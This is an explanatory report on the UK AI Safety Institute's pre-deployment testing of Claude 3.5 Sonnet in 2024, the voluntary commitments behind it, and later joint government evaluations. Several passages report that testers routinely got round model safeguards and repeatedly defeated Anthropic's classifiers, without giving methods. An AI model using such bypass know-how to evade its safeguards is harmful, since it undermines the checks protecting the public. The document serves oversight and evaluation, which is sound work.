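# The UK AI Safety Institute's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 release

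## What companies and governments had promised before June 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released in June 2024. Before the release, Anthropic let the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a team of researchers inside the British government, test a near-final version. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In pre-deployment testing, as this practice is usually called, an outside body examines a model while the developer can still delay the release or add protections.

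The British government launched UK AISI in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It checks whether new models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or mount a cyberattack, and whether a model might escape its makers' control. The US government announced US AISI, also in November 2023, housed it in the standards agency NIST, and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (TIME, 2025) put UK AISI's funding at £100 million and its budget at around ten times that of US AISI.

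The institute received money but no legal powers. In its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe. It would exchange information with companies "on a voluntary basis". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told MPs on 13 December 2023 that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament. Her reason was that a law takes about a year to pass and the next models were due within six months (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

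Testing remained voluntary after Labour won the 2024 election, although the party had promised binding rules for the most powerful developers. In October 2025 a Labour minister, Kanishka Narayan, still described it as "voluntary collaboration" with developers (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments, Narayan replied that regulation of nearly all AI systems should happen where people use them (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). So in 2024 UK AISI could not demand a model from Anthropic or any other company. It could ask for one and remind companies of their commitments, but exactly what they had agreed to is hard to establish.

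### The access pledge of June 2023

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. TIME reported that all three agreed there to give his government access to their latest models before release. Sunak announced the deal on 12 June in his *PM London Tech Week speech*, saying the companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak, 2023).

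The phrase "early or priority access" left open whether the companies would share models before release, since "priority" access could mean a better connection to a model already on sale. Sunak said the purpose was to build better evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and to understand the opportunities and risks, but he did not mention release dates. Press coverage immediately made the promise sound firmer. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, left out "or priority" and reported that the companies would offer early access to new models.

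Officials did not know what access they had obtained. According to TIME, they had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical terms, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant. The government might get a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, which would allow much deeper inspection than a conversation with the model. Or it might get only a link to a company's own computers, where company staff could watch the tests.

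The UK government asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would want them too. Officials dropped the request once they realized they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. The two sides compromised on monitoring: the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information into the models.

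On 8 November 2023, five months after Sunak had announced that the three companies had agreed to give access, Matt Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that officials were still negotiating the access agreements. Clifford, who was Sunak's representative for that month's AI Safety Summit, called them "very complex documents" (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

### The Bletchley testing statement

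On 2 November 2023, at the summit in Bletchley Park, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from the main AI developers, including Anthropic. The UK, as chair, published an account of their conclusions, *Safety Testing* (2023). This Bletchley testing statement is a host's record of a session, which is much weaker in form than a treaty or a contract. Its exact wording matters because many later arguments rest on it.

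The participants acknowledged that it was critical to assess the risks of new models rigorously, both before and after deployment, but did not specify in that statement who should do so. They said developers have a responsibility "to devise and conduct safety testing", which most naturally means the developers' own testing. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models "developed within their countries", under local law and with help from other governments "as appropriate". They also said they "will plan to" share results with other countries where the developer will deploy the model, if they can do so safely, securely and appropriately.

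Because Anthropic is an American company, the statement's wording made the US government responsible for ensuring that someone outside Anthropic evaluated its models. The UK government, as the government of a country where people would use them, could hope to receive the findings. The June 2024 test reversed these roles, since the UK tested the model and gave the US its findings. Little in the statement suggested such an arrangement, but it did not rule it out, because it left unchanged every government's duty to protect its citizens from models deployed on its territory.

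The statement contains no explicit promise by a company to submit a model to a government. The closest it comes is the opening sentence, in which leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. A company that endorsed that sentence and then refused all cooperation would look bad, but it would not have broken any specific commitment.

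Sunak described the outcome in much stronger terms that same day. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he announced that governments and AI companies had "reached a landmark agreement" to "work together" on safety tests of new models before their release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". No such agreement appears in the statement, so Sunak was either referring to a separate understanding or overstating what had been agreed.

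City AM reported in *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* that the UK government would test new models before their release, although Sunak had spoken only of working together. In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the new institute and looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but he did not specify a model or a date.

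Over the next six weeks ministers and officials repeated the strong version of the claim to Parliament. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing of their next models for the most extreme risks, and that all nine had "signed up". The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement of 9 November, similarly states that the UK had welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the institute on such testing. Donelan said in her December evidence to the same committee that the companies had voluntarily signed up "to allow for pre-deployment testing".

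Asked about access, Clifford said, "It is a non-binding agreement between the parties," and added that in theory the companies could renege and walk away the next day. When an MP asked whether the developers had agreed to give full access, he said the published statement showed that they had agreed to provide access consistent with testing for extreme national security risks, but the statement contains no such sentence.

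### The dispute of spring 2024

In late April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access to a model before release. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and four people close to the matter said neither had let the institute test them in advance. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a UK test. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how governments might test models before deployment. He called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

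Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained instead that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and said Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. That position is self-serving, but it also fits the Bletchley text fairly well, since the text divides the work by country of development. Clark's remark is consistent with what Clifford had told MPs about the difficulty of the access agreements. In these remarks, neither Clark nor Clegg confirmed or denied that his company had made a promise.

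Several people took the article as proof that the companies had broken their word, while others looked for the original promise. On an AI safety forum, one commenter found the Bletchley testing statement, which the news reports had not linked to, and argued that it contained no affirmative commitment by any company to submit future models to UK AISI. The remaining evidence of a promise was Sunak's speech, and Sunak had a motive to claim more than he had secured. The commenter worried that if people attacked companies for breaking promises they never made, the companies would have less reason to keep the ones they did make.

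People who replied accepted the point about the text but disputed what followed from it. One had heard from many people in AI policy, including some at UK AISI, that the companies had made such commitments. In a related discussion, another writer thought a verbal or handshake agreement was very likely, because the companies had seen the government's public claims and had not contradicted them. In this writer's view, the companies had violated the spirit of an agreement but nothing in writing. A sceptic answered that the informal agreement may have been only the summit session itself. Some argued that a company should correct people if it knows they believe it has made a promise. Others thought this was unreasonable to ask of the companies, because they were still negotiating with the government and would have had to contradict the prime minister publicly.

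The ministers' statements to Parliament are probably the best evidence that the companies and the government reached some kind of understanding, since a minister who misleads MPs runs a real risk. But Clifford's answer referred the MP only to the published text. Accounts also differ on how many companies were involved. Clifford counted nine, while Computer Weekly wrote in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open up their systems. A spoken understanding seems more likely than not, but nobody has published its terms, and without them it is difficult to see how anyone could show that a company had breached it.

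A forum participant also disputed Politico's facts, saying that people at UK AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had told them privately that the article was very wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. The participant said more detail was impossible because information about unreleased models is secret. This claim is second-hand and anonymous, and later reporting gives it little support. In January 2025 TIME reported that the institute had tested at least three leading models before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of these, only Gemini Ultra came out before Politico's article. There may have been others, but Politico's account that only Google DeepMind had cooperated by April still looks about right.

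### The UK–US memorandum

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The next day, the UK government published a summary of its key elements, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), which is worded throughout as a set of intentions. The institutes "intend to" develop an interoperable programme of work, so that each can use what the other produces, and a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. They also intend to collaborate on technical research and explore staff exchanges. Both governments intend to seek similar partnerships with other countries and work on international standards for safety testing.

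The plan set a modest goal for testing, "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This would not have been a pre-deployment test, because the public can already use such a model.

The memorandum's plan for sharing information was wider. It covered the full "breadth of their activities", subject to national laws and regulations, "and contracts". For a company like Anthropic, contracts may be the most important of these limits, because UK AISI obtained models through agreements with their developers. Clifford had told MPs that these agreements had to deal with commercial secrets and intellectual property. A developer could presumably also use its agreement to allow or forbid sending results to Washington.

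### The Seoul commitments

Seven weeks later, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to a set of voluntary written promises. The British government published them on 21 May as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, a policy archive, keeps a copy of the full text under the same title (2024).

Under the first commitment, companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Their assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The commitment's examples of external evaluators are "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". This is a light duty, because the clause does not oblige a company without external results to obtain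 any. The preamble is slightly firmer. In it, the companies affirm that they will carry out "internal and external red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find out how it fails, though the companies can still choose the external testers.

Companies should also take input from their home governments, as appropriate, when setting the thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable. If a company cannot publish details for reasons of safety or commercial secrecy, it should still share them with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". This leaves open who should learn what and when, a question Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University addressed in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025).

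The commitments define a home government as that of "the country in which the organisation is headquartered", which for Anthropic is the United States. None of the sixteen original signatories had its headquarters in the UK. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent was the signatory. The British government was therefore not the home government of any of them, although it had co-hosted the summit and ran the best-funded testing institute in the world. UK AISI could still take part as an independent evaluator, or as a body that the US government deemed appropriate.

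Under the final commitment, companies agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. The words "if at all" mean that a company could comply without involving any government, provided it said so.

Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over access, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". On 28 May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) described the institute's reported difficulties in getting access to unreleased models as, "if accurate, a major concern". The committee referred to "the promised independent assessment", so it treated the promise as a fact. Computer Weekly reported that the committee also called on the government to confirm which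 models UK AISI had tested.

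## The June 2024 test and what was made public

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, less than two months after Politico's report on the missing tests. In two sentences in the launch announcement's section on safety and privacy, Anthropic wrote that it had recently provided the model to UK AISI "for pre-deployment safety evaluation", and that the institute had completed its tests and shared the results with US AISI. Anthropic reused the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an upgraded model in October 2024, so the first version is called the "June model" here.

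Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, released with the model, gave a little more detail. It supplements the document in which the company describes the abilities and safety tests of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic listed UK AISI among the outside partners that had independently assessed the model, and specified that the institute had tested "a near-final model". It also wrote that METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, had separately done "an initial exploration of the model's autonomy-relevant capabilities".

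Almost everything known about the UK test comes from these few sentences, which Anthropic wrote about its own product. UK AISI confirmed to the press that the test took place.

### What "near-final" leaves open

Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had provided "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" to the institute and, more precisely, in the addendum that the institute had tested a near-final model. UK AISI therefore tested something slightly different from what the public received. Anthropic did not describe the difference, which could have been a few small fixes or another round of training in when to refuse a request. The announcement does report that Anthropic used advice from child safety experts at the organisation Thorn to fine-tune its models and update its classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful content. But Anthropic gave no dates for this work, so it is unclear whether the version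 UK AISI tested already included it.

How much this matters depends on what the institute measured. A model's knowledge of chemistry, or its skill at finding flaws in software, probably changes little in the last weeks before release. How often it refuses requests can change a lot with a small amount of extra training, or overnight if the developer adds a filter. The released model would therefore tend to match the findings about abilities but might not match those about safeguards.

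The institutes knew about this problem. In their report on the upgraded model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that they had assessed a pre-deployment version and that tests of an updated one "may yield different findings". In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in late 2024, UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which developers could supply earlier. These would have to be similar enough to the final product, and the institute regarded the definition of "similar" as an open scientific question.

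### Which memorandum Anthropic meant

Anthropic wrote in both documents that UK AISI had shared its results "as part of a Memorandum of Understanding", followed by the words "made possible by the partnership" between the two institutes. It is unclear whether "made possible" refers to the memorandum or to the sharing. If it refers to the memorandum, the partnership came first and the memorandum was a second agreement, perhaps one that Anthropic had signed. If it refers to the sharing, the memorandum is probably the UK–US memorandum of 1 April 2024, which created the partnership.

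The second reading is much more likely. In the addendum, Anthropic supported the sentence by citing the US Department of Commerce's April 2024 press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, in which "partnership" means what the two governments set up by signing the memorandum. UK AISI also called that agreement an "MoU". The first known agreement between Anthropic and US AISI dates from August 2024, when, as TIME reported, the American institute secured access to unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An earlier, unannounced agreement is still possible. UK AISI must have had some understanding with Anthropic to receive the model, and neither side has published its terms.

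If Anthropic did mean the UK–US memorandum, the relevant clause is the one on sharing information across all the institutes' activities, subject to laws and contracts. The clause on joint testing cannot apply, because it concerned a publicly accessible model. The US Department of Commerce was more specific than the British summary, saying that the two countries would share "vital information about the capabilities and risks associated with AI models". Test results for an unreleased model clearly belong in that category. Donelan had also told MPs and peers that the institutes' joint work would put them "in a good position to evaluate the next generation of advanced AI models" (UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)).

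Anthropic's announcement of the transfer suggests that the company had agreed to it. Anthropic described the transfer in the past tense, so US AISI had received results by the day of release, but Anthropic did not say whether these were the full findings or a summary.

Anthropic also did not present the test as fulfilling a promise to Britain. In the addendum, it cited its July 2023 commitments to the White House, the October 2023 G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments, all voluntary, to explain why it runs its own safety tests before every major release, even when its internal rules do not require them. It mentioned UK AISI only in the next paragraph and did not link it to any of these commitments. Anthropic did not mention in either document the Bletchley testing statement or the access pledge that Sunak had announced in 2023.

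This omission is noticeable because British politicians had treated pre-deployment testing that spring as something the companies owed them. It may mean only that Anthropic's staff cited the texts with the clearest wording. But it still means the test cannot settle whether the companies had made a promise, since a company can cooperate without believing it has to.

### The test's place in Anthropic's own process

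Anthropic tests and protects its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. The policy called for a full evaluation after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Anthropic had run the full evaluation on Claude 3 Opus, until then its most capable model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below the fourfold threshold, so the policy did not require another.

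Effective compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. On Anthropic's internal test of fixing bugs or adding features in open-source software, the June model solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic also saw gains over Opus in the areas it considers risky. If the company had tested only when the compute threshold required it, it would have released a considerably more capable model with little scrutiny. Anthropic chose to test anyway, on the grounds that it still had a lot to learn about evaluations.

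Anthropic's safety teams examined three areas. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they ran automated tests of the model's knowledge and measured how much it helped non-experts with related tasks. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. For autonomy, they checked whether it could write code good enough to pass predefined tests. In each area they set a "threshold of concern" low enough to give warning before the model reached the next safety level. If the model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to convene a council of its Responsible Scaling Officer, evaluation leaders and outside experts to consider whether the model needed more intensive tests or stronger protections.

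The model crossed none of the thresholds. Anthropic placed it at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which by the company's definition meant that it "does not pose risk of catastrophic harm".

Anthropic credited this classification to its own red-teaming in the announcement and to "our assessments" in the addendum. It then mentioned the British test as an addition. Anthropic never wrote that it had waited for UK AISI's findings before releasing the model, or that those findings could have changed the safety level. It also did not explain what would have happened if UK AISI had found something alarming that its own teams had missed.

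UK AISI did not claim a say in the matter either. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) called the institute's work "a secondary check" and said that its feedback to companies came without any guarantee of accuracy. A serious warning from the institute would surely have carried some weight with Anthropic, which had signed the Seoul commitments only a month earlier, but it would have worked through embarrassment and persuasion because no published rule made it binding.

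### The results UK AISI said it would publish

On 21 June, the day after the release, the regulatory news service MLex reported that UK AISI had confirmed the test. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called Anthropic's disclosure "a rare move" and understood the model to be only the second that any developer had submitted to the institute. The first had come from Google DeepMind. This is consistent with UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) from a month earlier, in which its chair, Ian Hogarth, mentioned a test of one unnamed frontier model before deployment and promised to share more "in due course". That model was most likely Google's Gemini Ultra.

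The institute also told MLex that it would publish a portion of its results for Anthropic's model at some point. This was standard policy, as the institute had written in February that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, told Parliament nearly the same thing on 9 May.

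UK AISI does not appear to have published any results from the June test. The results it had released in May came from models that were already public, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted that the institute would not name those models. In October 2024 another minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament in general terms that the institute evaluates frontier models. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI referred to "several pre-deployment tests" but gave no findings from any of them.

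In November the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models and worked with companies including Anthropic. They said it could not release all its results "since they often contain sensitive material".

The closest thing to a publication came later that month, in the joint report on the upgraded model. US AISI and UK AISI included the June model for comparison, but they used the version Anthropic had released, so the scores are not those of the pre-deployment test. UK AISI may have felt that this was enough to keep its word to MLex, but it did not say so in the report.

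The government became less forthcoming after that. In January 2026, an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access.

METR did publish a report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which its list *Evaluation reports* dates to 30 October 2024, four months after the release. The comparison is a little unfair to UK AISI, because METR studies autonomy and does not handle secret information about weapons. Still, UK AISI's tests covered more than chemical and biological weapons, so it is hard to believe that every result was too sensitive to publish.

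### What remains unknown

Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI has published the list of tests, the scores, the dates or the length of the testing. They have also not said what level of access the institute had, or whether Anthropic changed anything because of the findings.

UK AISI probably gave the June model tests similar to those in its April 2024 exercise on public models, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and the ability to act autonomously. The length of the June test is harder to guess. UK AISI's *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing. A light, automated check takes one to two weeks including the report, a standard round with some manual work takes one to two weeks of testing, and a deep investigation with experts can take several weeks. But the institute presented this as a pilot and an ideal, and the June test may not have followed it.

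Anthropic did not say whether it changed the model in response to UK AISI's test, though it did say what it had done with Thorn's advice. UK AISI may have found nothing that needed fixing, or it may have found something that neither side wanted to describe. TIME reported that the institute often withholds both its results and whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

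The depth of access drew criticism on the day of the release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, argued in a forum post that UK AISI seemed to have had only "maximally shallow access" (Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). Stein-Perlman had no inside information about the test, but reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any. Stein-Perlman also relied on the wording of the addendum. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look less capable than it is, so Anthropic had used techniques described in the addendum as "internal research techniques" to get answers without refusals. Stein-Perlman took "internal" to mean that UK AISI had not been able to use them.

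Both inferences are reasonable but weak. Anthropic wrote so little about the test that any one missing detail proves little, and it did not describe METR's access either. The phrase about internal techniques comes from an account of Anthropic's own evaluations, where it had no particular reason to discuss what it had shared with others. UK AISI also had its own methods for getting around refusals. In February, it had reported that basic prompting could immediately break the safeguards of the models it studied, and that more sophisticated attacks took only a couple of hours.

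Later evidence gives Stein-Perlman's guess some support. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI wrote that, in its experience, outside testers need a "helpful only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse, and the ability to switch safeguards off and fine-tune the model. UK AISI would have had little reason to ask for all of this if every developer already provided it. But this does not establish what Anthropic provided in June, and the evidence does not support a word as strong as "maximally".

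Stein-Perlman thought the test was better than nothing even if access was shallow, but worried that UK AISI could then miss a dangerous ability that users would eventually find, since users would have far more time and better techniques. Stein-Perlman contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had given outside testers "the ability to turn down or turn off safety filters". Anthropic acknowledged that its own tests, even with its internal techniques, might understate what a version without refusal training could do, because the model might hedge its answers on worrying subjects.

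The point about time holds however deep the access was. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that they had the upgraded model for a limited period, and that they expected users to find ways of improving its performance and bypassing its safeguards that the institutes had not found.

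## How testing by both governments became regular, 2024 to mid-2026

On 29 August 2024, ten weeks after Anthropic released the June model, NIST announced that US AISI had signed separate memoranda of understanding, neither legally binding, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the companies would also work together on research into how to evaluate and reduce risks.

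Until then, US AISI had depended on UK AISI for its knowledge of an unreleased Anthropic model. The new agreements gave Anthropic's home government its own access, which is roughly how the Bletchley testing statement had divided the work. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that US AISI still planned to work with UK AISI on its safety recommendations to the two companies.

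Jack Clark of Anthropic connected the agreement to the June test in a post on X, quoted in Jackson (2024), *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He wrote that the work with US AISI "will build on earlier work we did this year", and named UK AISI's pre-deployment test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as that work. This is the most direct evidence that the June test led to something, but it is a single sentence in a celebratory post, and Clark did not explain whether Anthropic was carrying over legal terms, technical arrangements or only experience. Still, Anthropic had agreed to pre-deployment testing with a second government four months after Clark called such testing very difficult to implement.

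### The joint test of the upgraded model

The new arrangement produced its first public result that autumn. US AISI and UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the company released the model on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their technical report and a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, on 19 November.

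The tests covered four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against misuse. The work was only partly joint, because each institute ran its own tests with its own tasks. The two teams then helped each other improve their methods and interpret the results. For comparison, they used the June model and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, although not every test included all three.

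In most of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking actions as well as answering questions. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out inside an isolated virtual computer and included the result in the next prompt. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before running the full set of tests, staff tried the set-up on practice tasks and fixed faults in their prompts and tools, because a badly built tool can make a capable model look weak.

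The table gives the main scores for the upgraded model, the June model and GPT-4o.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded model | June model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| 14 cyber tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 0% |
| 40 public cyber challenges, average per attempt | US AISI | 26.5% | 25.3% | 19.0% |
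| 9 machine-learning tasks, scored against the best human result | US AISI | 57.3% | 46.2% | 22.5% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 29% | 35% |

On UK AISI's scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. The institute's two cyber scores count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This is sensible for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again. By the same measure, the upgraded model solved 32.5% of US AISI's public challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model's 35%.

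UK AISI also examined how much human help the model would need on tasks it had failed. On three cyber tasks, its testers gave the model hints or stepped in to correct its course. Even with this help, the model completed none of the three, though it consistently found two of the target's three weaknesses on one task and worked out a correct plan on another.

For biology, US AISI used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory work. The upgraded model did significantly worse than human experts at planning gene-cloning procedures, correcting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about as well at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences once US AISI had given it software for analysing the sequences. This suggests that a test without such tools would have understated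 what users could do with the model. UK AISI also tested biology but chose not to publish its findings.

On safeguards, both institutes found that users could routinely get round the protections they tested, as earlier research had found with other companies' models.

US AISI and UK AISI wrote that nobody should read the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate to release. They had tuned their agents to work well with the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison with OpenAI's models was not quite fair. They had also spent far less on each task than a human professional would cost, and a determined user could spend more. UK AISI did not test three areas of cyber skill, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It also said it had not run some software and reasoning tasks the intended number of times, and that it might have recorded some technical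 faults as failures by the model.

### What the joint test adds about the June model

The June model came close to the upgraded one on UK AISI's cyber tasks. The seven-point gap at apprentice level was one task out of fourteen. The June model did worse than GPT-4o at general reasoning, and US AISI described all the models' biology results as comparable.

If UK AISI used similar tasks before the June release, it most likely found that the model did beginners' hacking exercises well but only occasionally managed anything harder. That would fit Anthropic's conclusion that the June model had crossed none of its thresholds of concern, but it would not confirm it, because Anthropic set those thresholds on different tests. The June testers may also have had cruder agents than the ones the institutes prepared for the autumn exercise. UK AISI studied the June model's safeguards before it turned to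 the upgraded model, but the institutes did not say whether it did so before or after the June release.

In June, the UK government tested the model and the US government received the results. In the autumn, both governments ran tests and reported to Anthropic before release. Publication changed even more. Anthropic had published a few sentences about the June testing, but in November the governments published a technical report of more than forty pages, with task descriptions, margins of error and a list of things that had gone wrong.

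Like UK AISI in June, the institutes did not say whether Anthropic had changed anything because of the findings. Their report came out four weeks after the upgraded model, so people deciding on launch day whether to use it knew no more about government findings than they had in June.

### OpenAI's o1

The institutes extended joint testing to a second company within a month. On 18 December 2024, thirteen days after OpenAI released o1, US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They tested o1 on biology, cyberattacks and software development, and compared it with other models, including both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This time they reported nothing on safeguards, and UK AISI again did not publish its biology findings. US AISI brought in experts from other parts of the American government, including the National Security Agency for cyber and the National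 Institutes of Health for biology.

On most tests o1 performed about as well as the comparison models. It did better on US AISI's public cyber challenges, where it solved 45%, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. The next best model solved 35%. On UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks o1 scored 36%, below the best comparison model's 46%.

Some of the weaker scores may have come from the version OpenAI supplied. It had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the institutes had to adjust their prompts and help the agent recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and declined to make claims about other versions of o1. A small technical defect in an early version can hide an ability that users may later find in the finished product. The June test of a "near-final" version raised a milder form of this problem.

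### New names and deeper access

UK AISI changed its name in February 2025, and US AISI became CAISI later that year. Both new names dropped the word "safety". Critics of the UK change objected that the government was also narrowing the institute's remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government appeared no longer to see bias and discrimination as a priority. He thought it might leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed, including some it had promised to tackle through the institute.

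Birtwistle's complaint was fair about the institute's work as a whole, but the change made little difference to pre-deployment testing because none of the published tests of 2024 had measured bias. They had covered biology, hacking, software and resistance to misuse.

Anthropic published the next substantial account of the two institutes' work, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on 12 September 2025. It described an "ongoing partnership" that had grown out of "initial consultations" over the past year, but did not mention the June 2024 test. Both institutes now had access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development, under separate agreements. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the institutes had tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the programs it uses to detect and block attempts to get round a model's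 safeguards.

Government testers had much deeper access than anything Anthropic had described in 2024. They received prototypes of protections before they went live and models at every level of protection, including versions with none. They could read internal documents on how the safeguards worked and on weaknesses that Anthropic already knew about. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew how close an attempt had come to succeeding. The two sides were in daily contact at critical times. UK AISI had asked in 2024 for models without refusal training and for the ability to switch safeguards off, and it now had both.

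Anthropic also reported what it had done with the findings, which had not been reported for either 2024 test. It had patched some of the weaknesses. In one case it decided that a patch would not be enough and restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of problem. Anthropic was describing its own products and had an interest in looking responsive. But it also admitted that government testers had repeatedly beaten its defences, which a company has little obvious reason to invent.

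UK AISI's companion page, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, contains no findings. The institute confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' posts. In November 2024 the governments had published the results while Anthropic stayed in the background, but this time Anthropic published them itself and gave no scores. Some of this reticence was justified, since a detailed public list of ways to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, but outsiders had to take the most useful results of the testing on trust.

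### The Mythos models

Publication changed again in 2026, after Anthropic trained a model that was far better at hacking than its predecessors. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, but decided against a general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. "Pre-deployment" therefore had a narrower meaning than in 2024, when a test came shortly before anyone could sign up to use the model.

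Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a much longer successor to the 2024 addendum, that it had given the model to external groups "including government organizations" and used their results in its overall assessment of risk. In its accounts of this testing, it named the research groups METR and Epoch AI but not other testers, including those who had examined the model's cyber abilities. The cyber testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their simulated attacks on a corporate network, and that it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment.

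UK AISI was very probably one of them. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the same success and the same failure, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote in *That Mythos moment* that the institute had received early access. The spelling also suggests this, since the anonymous passage uses the British "defences" in an otherwise American document.

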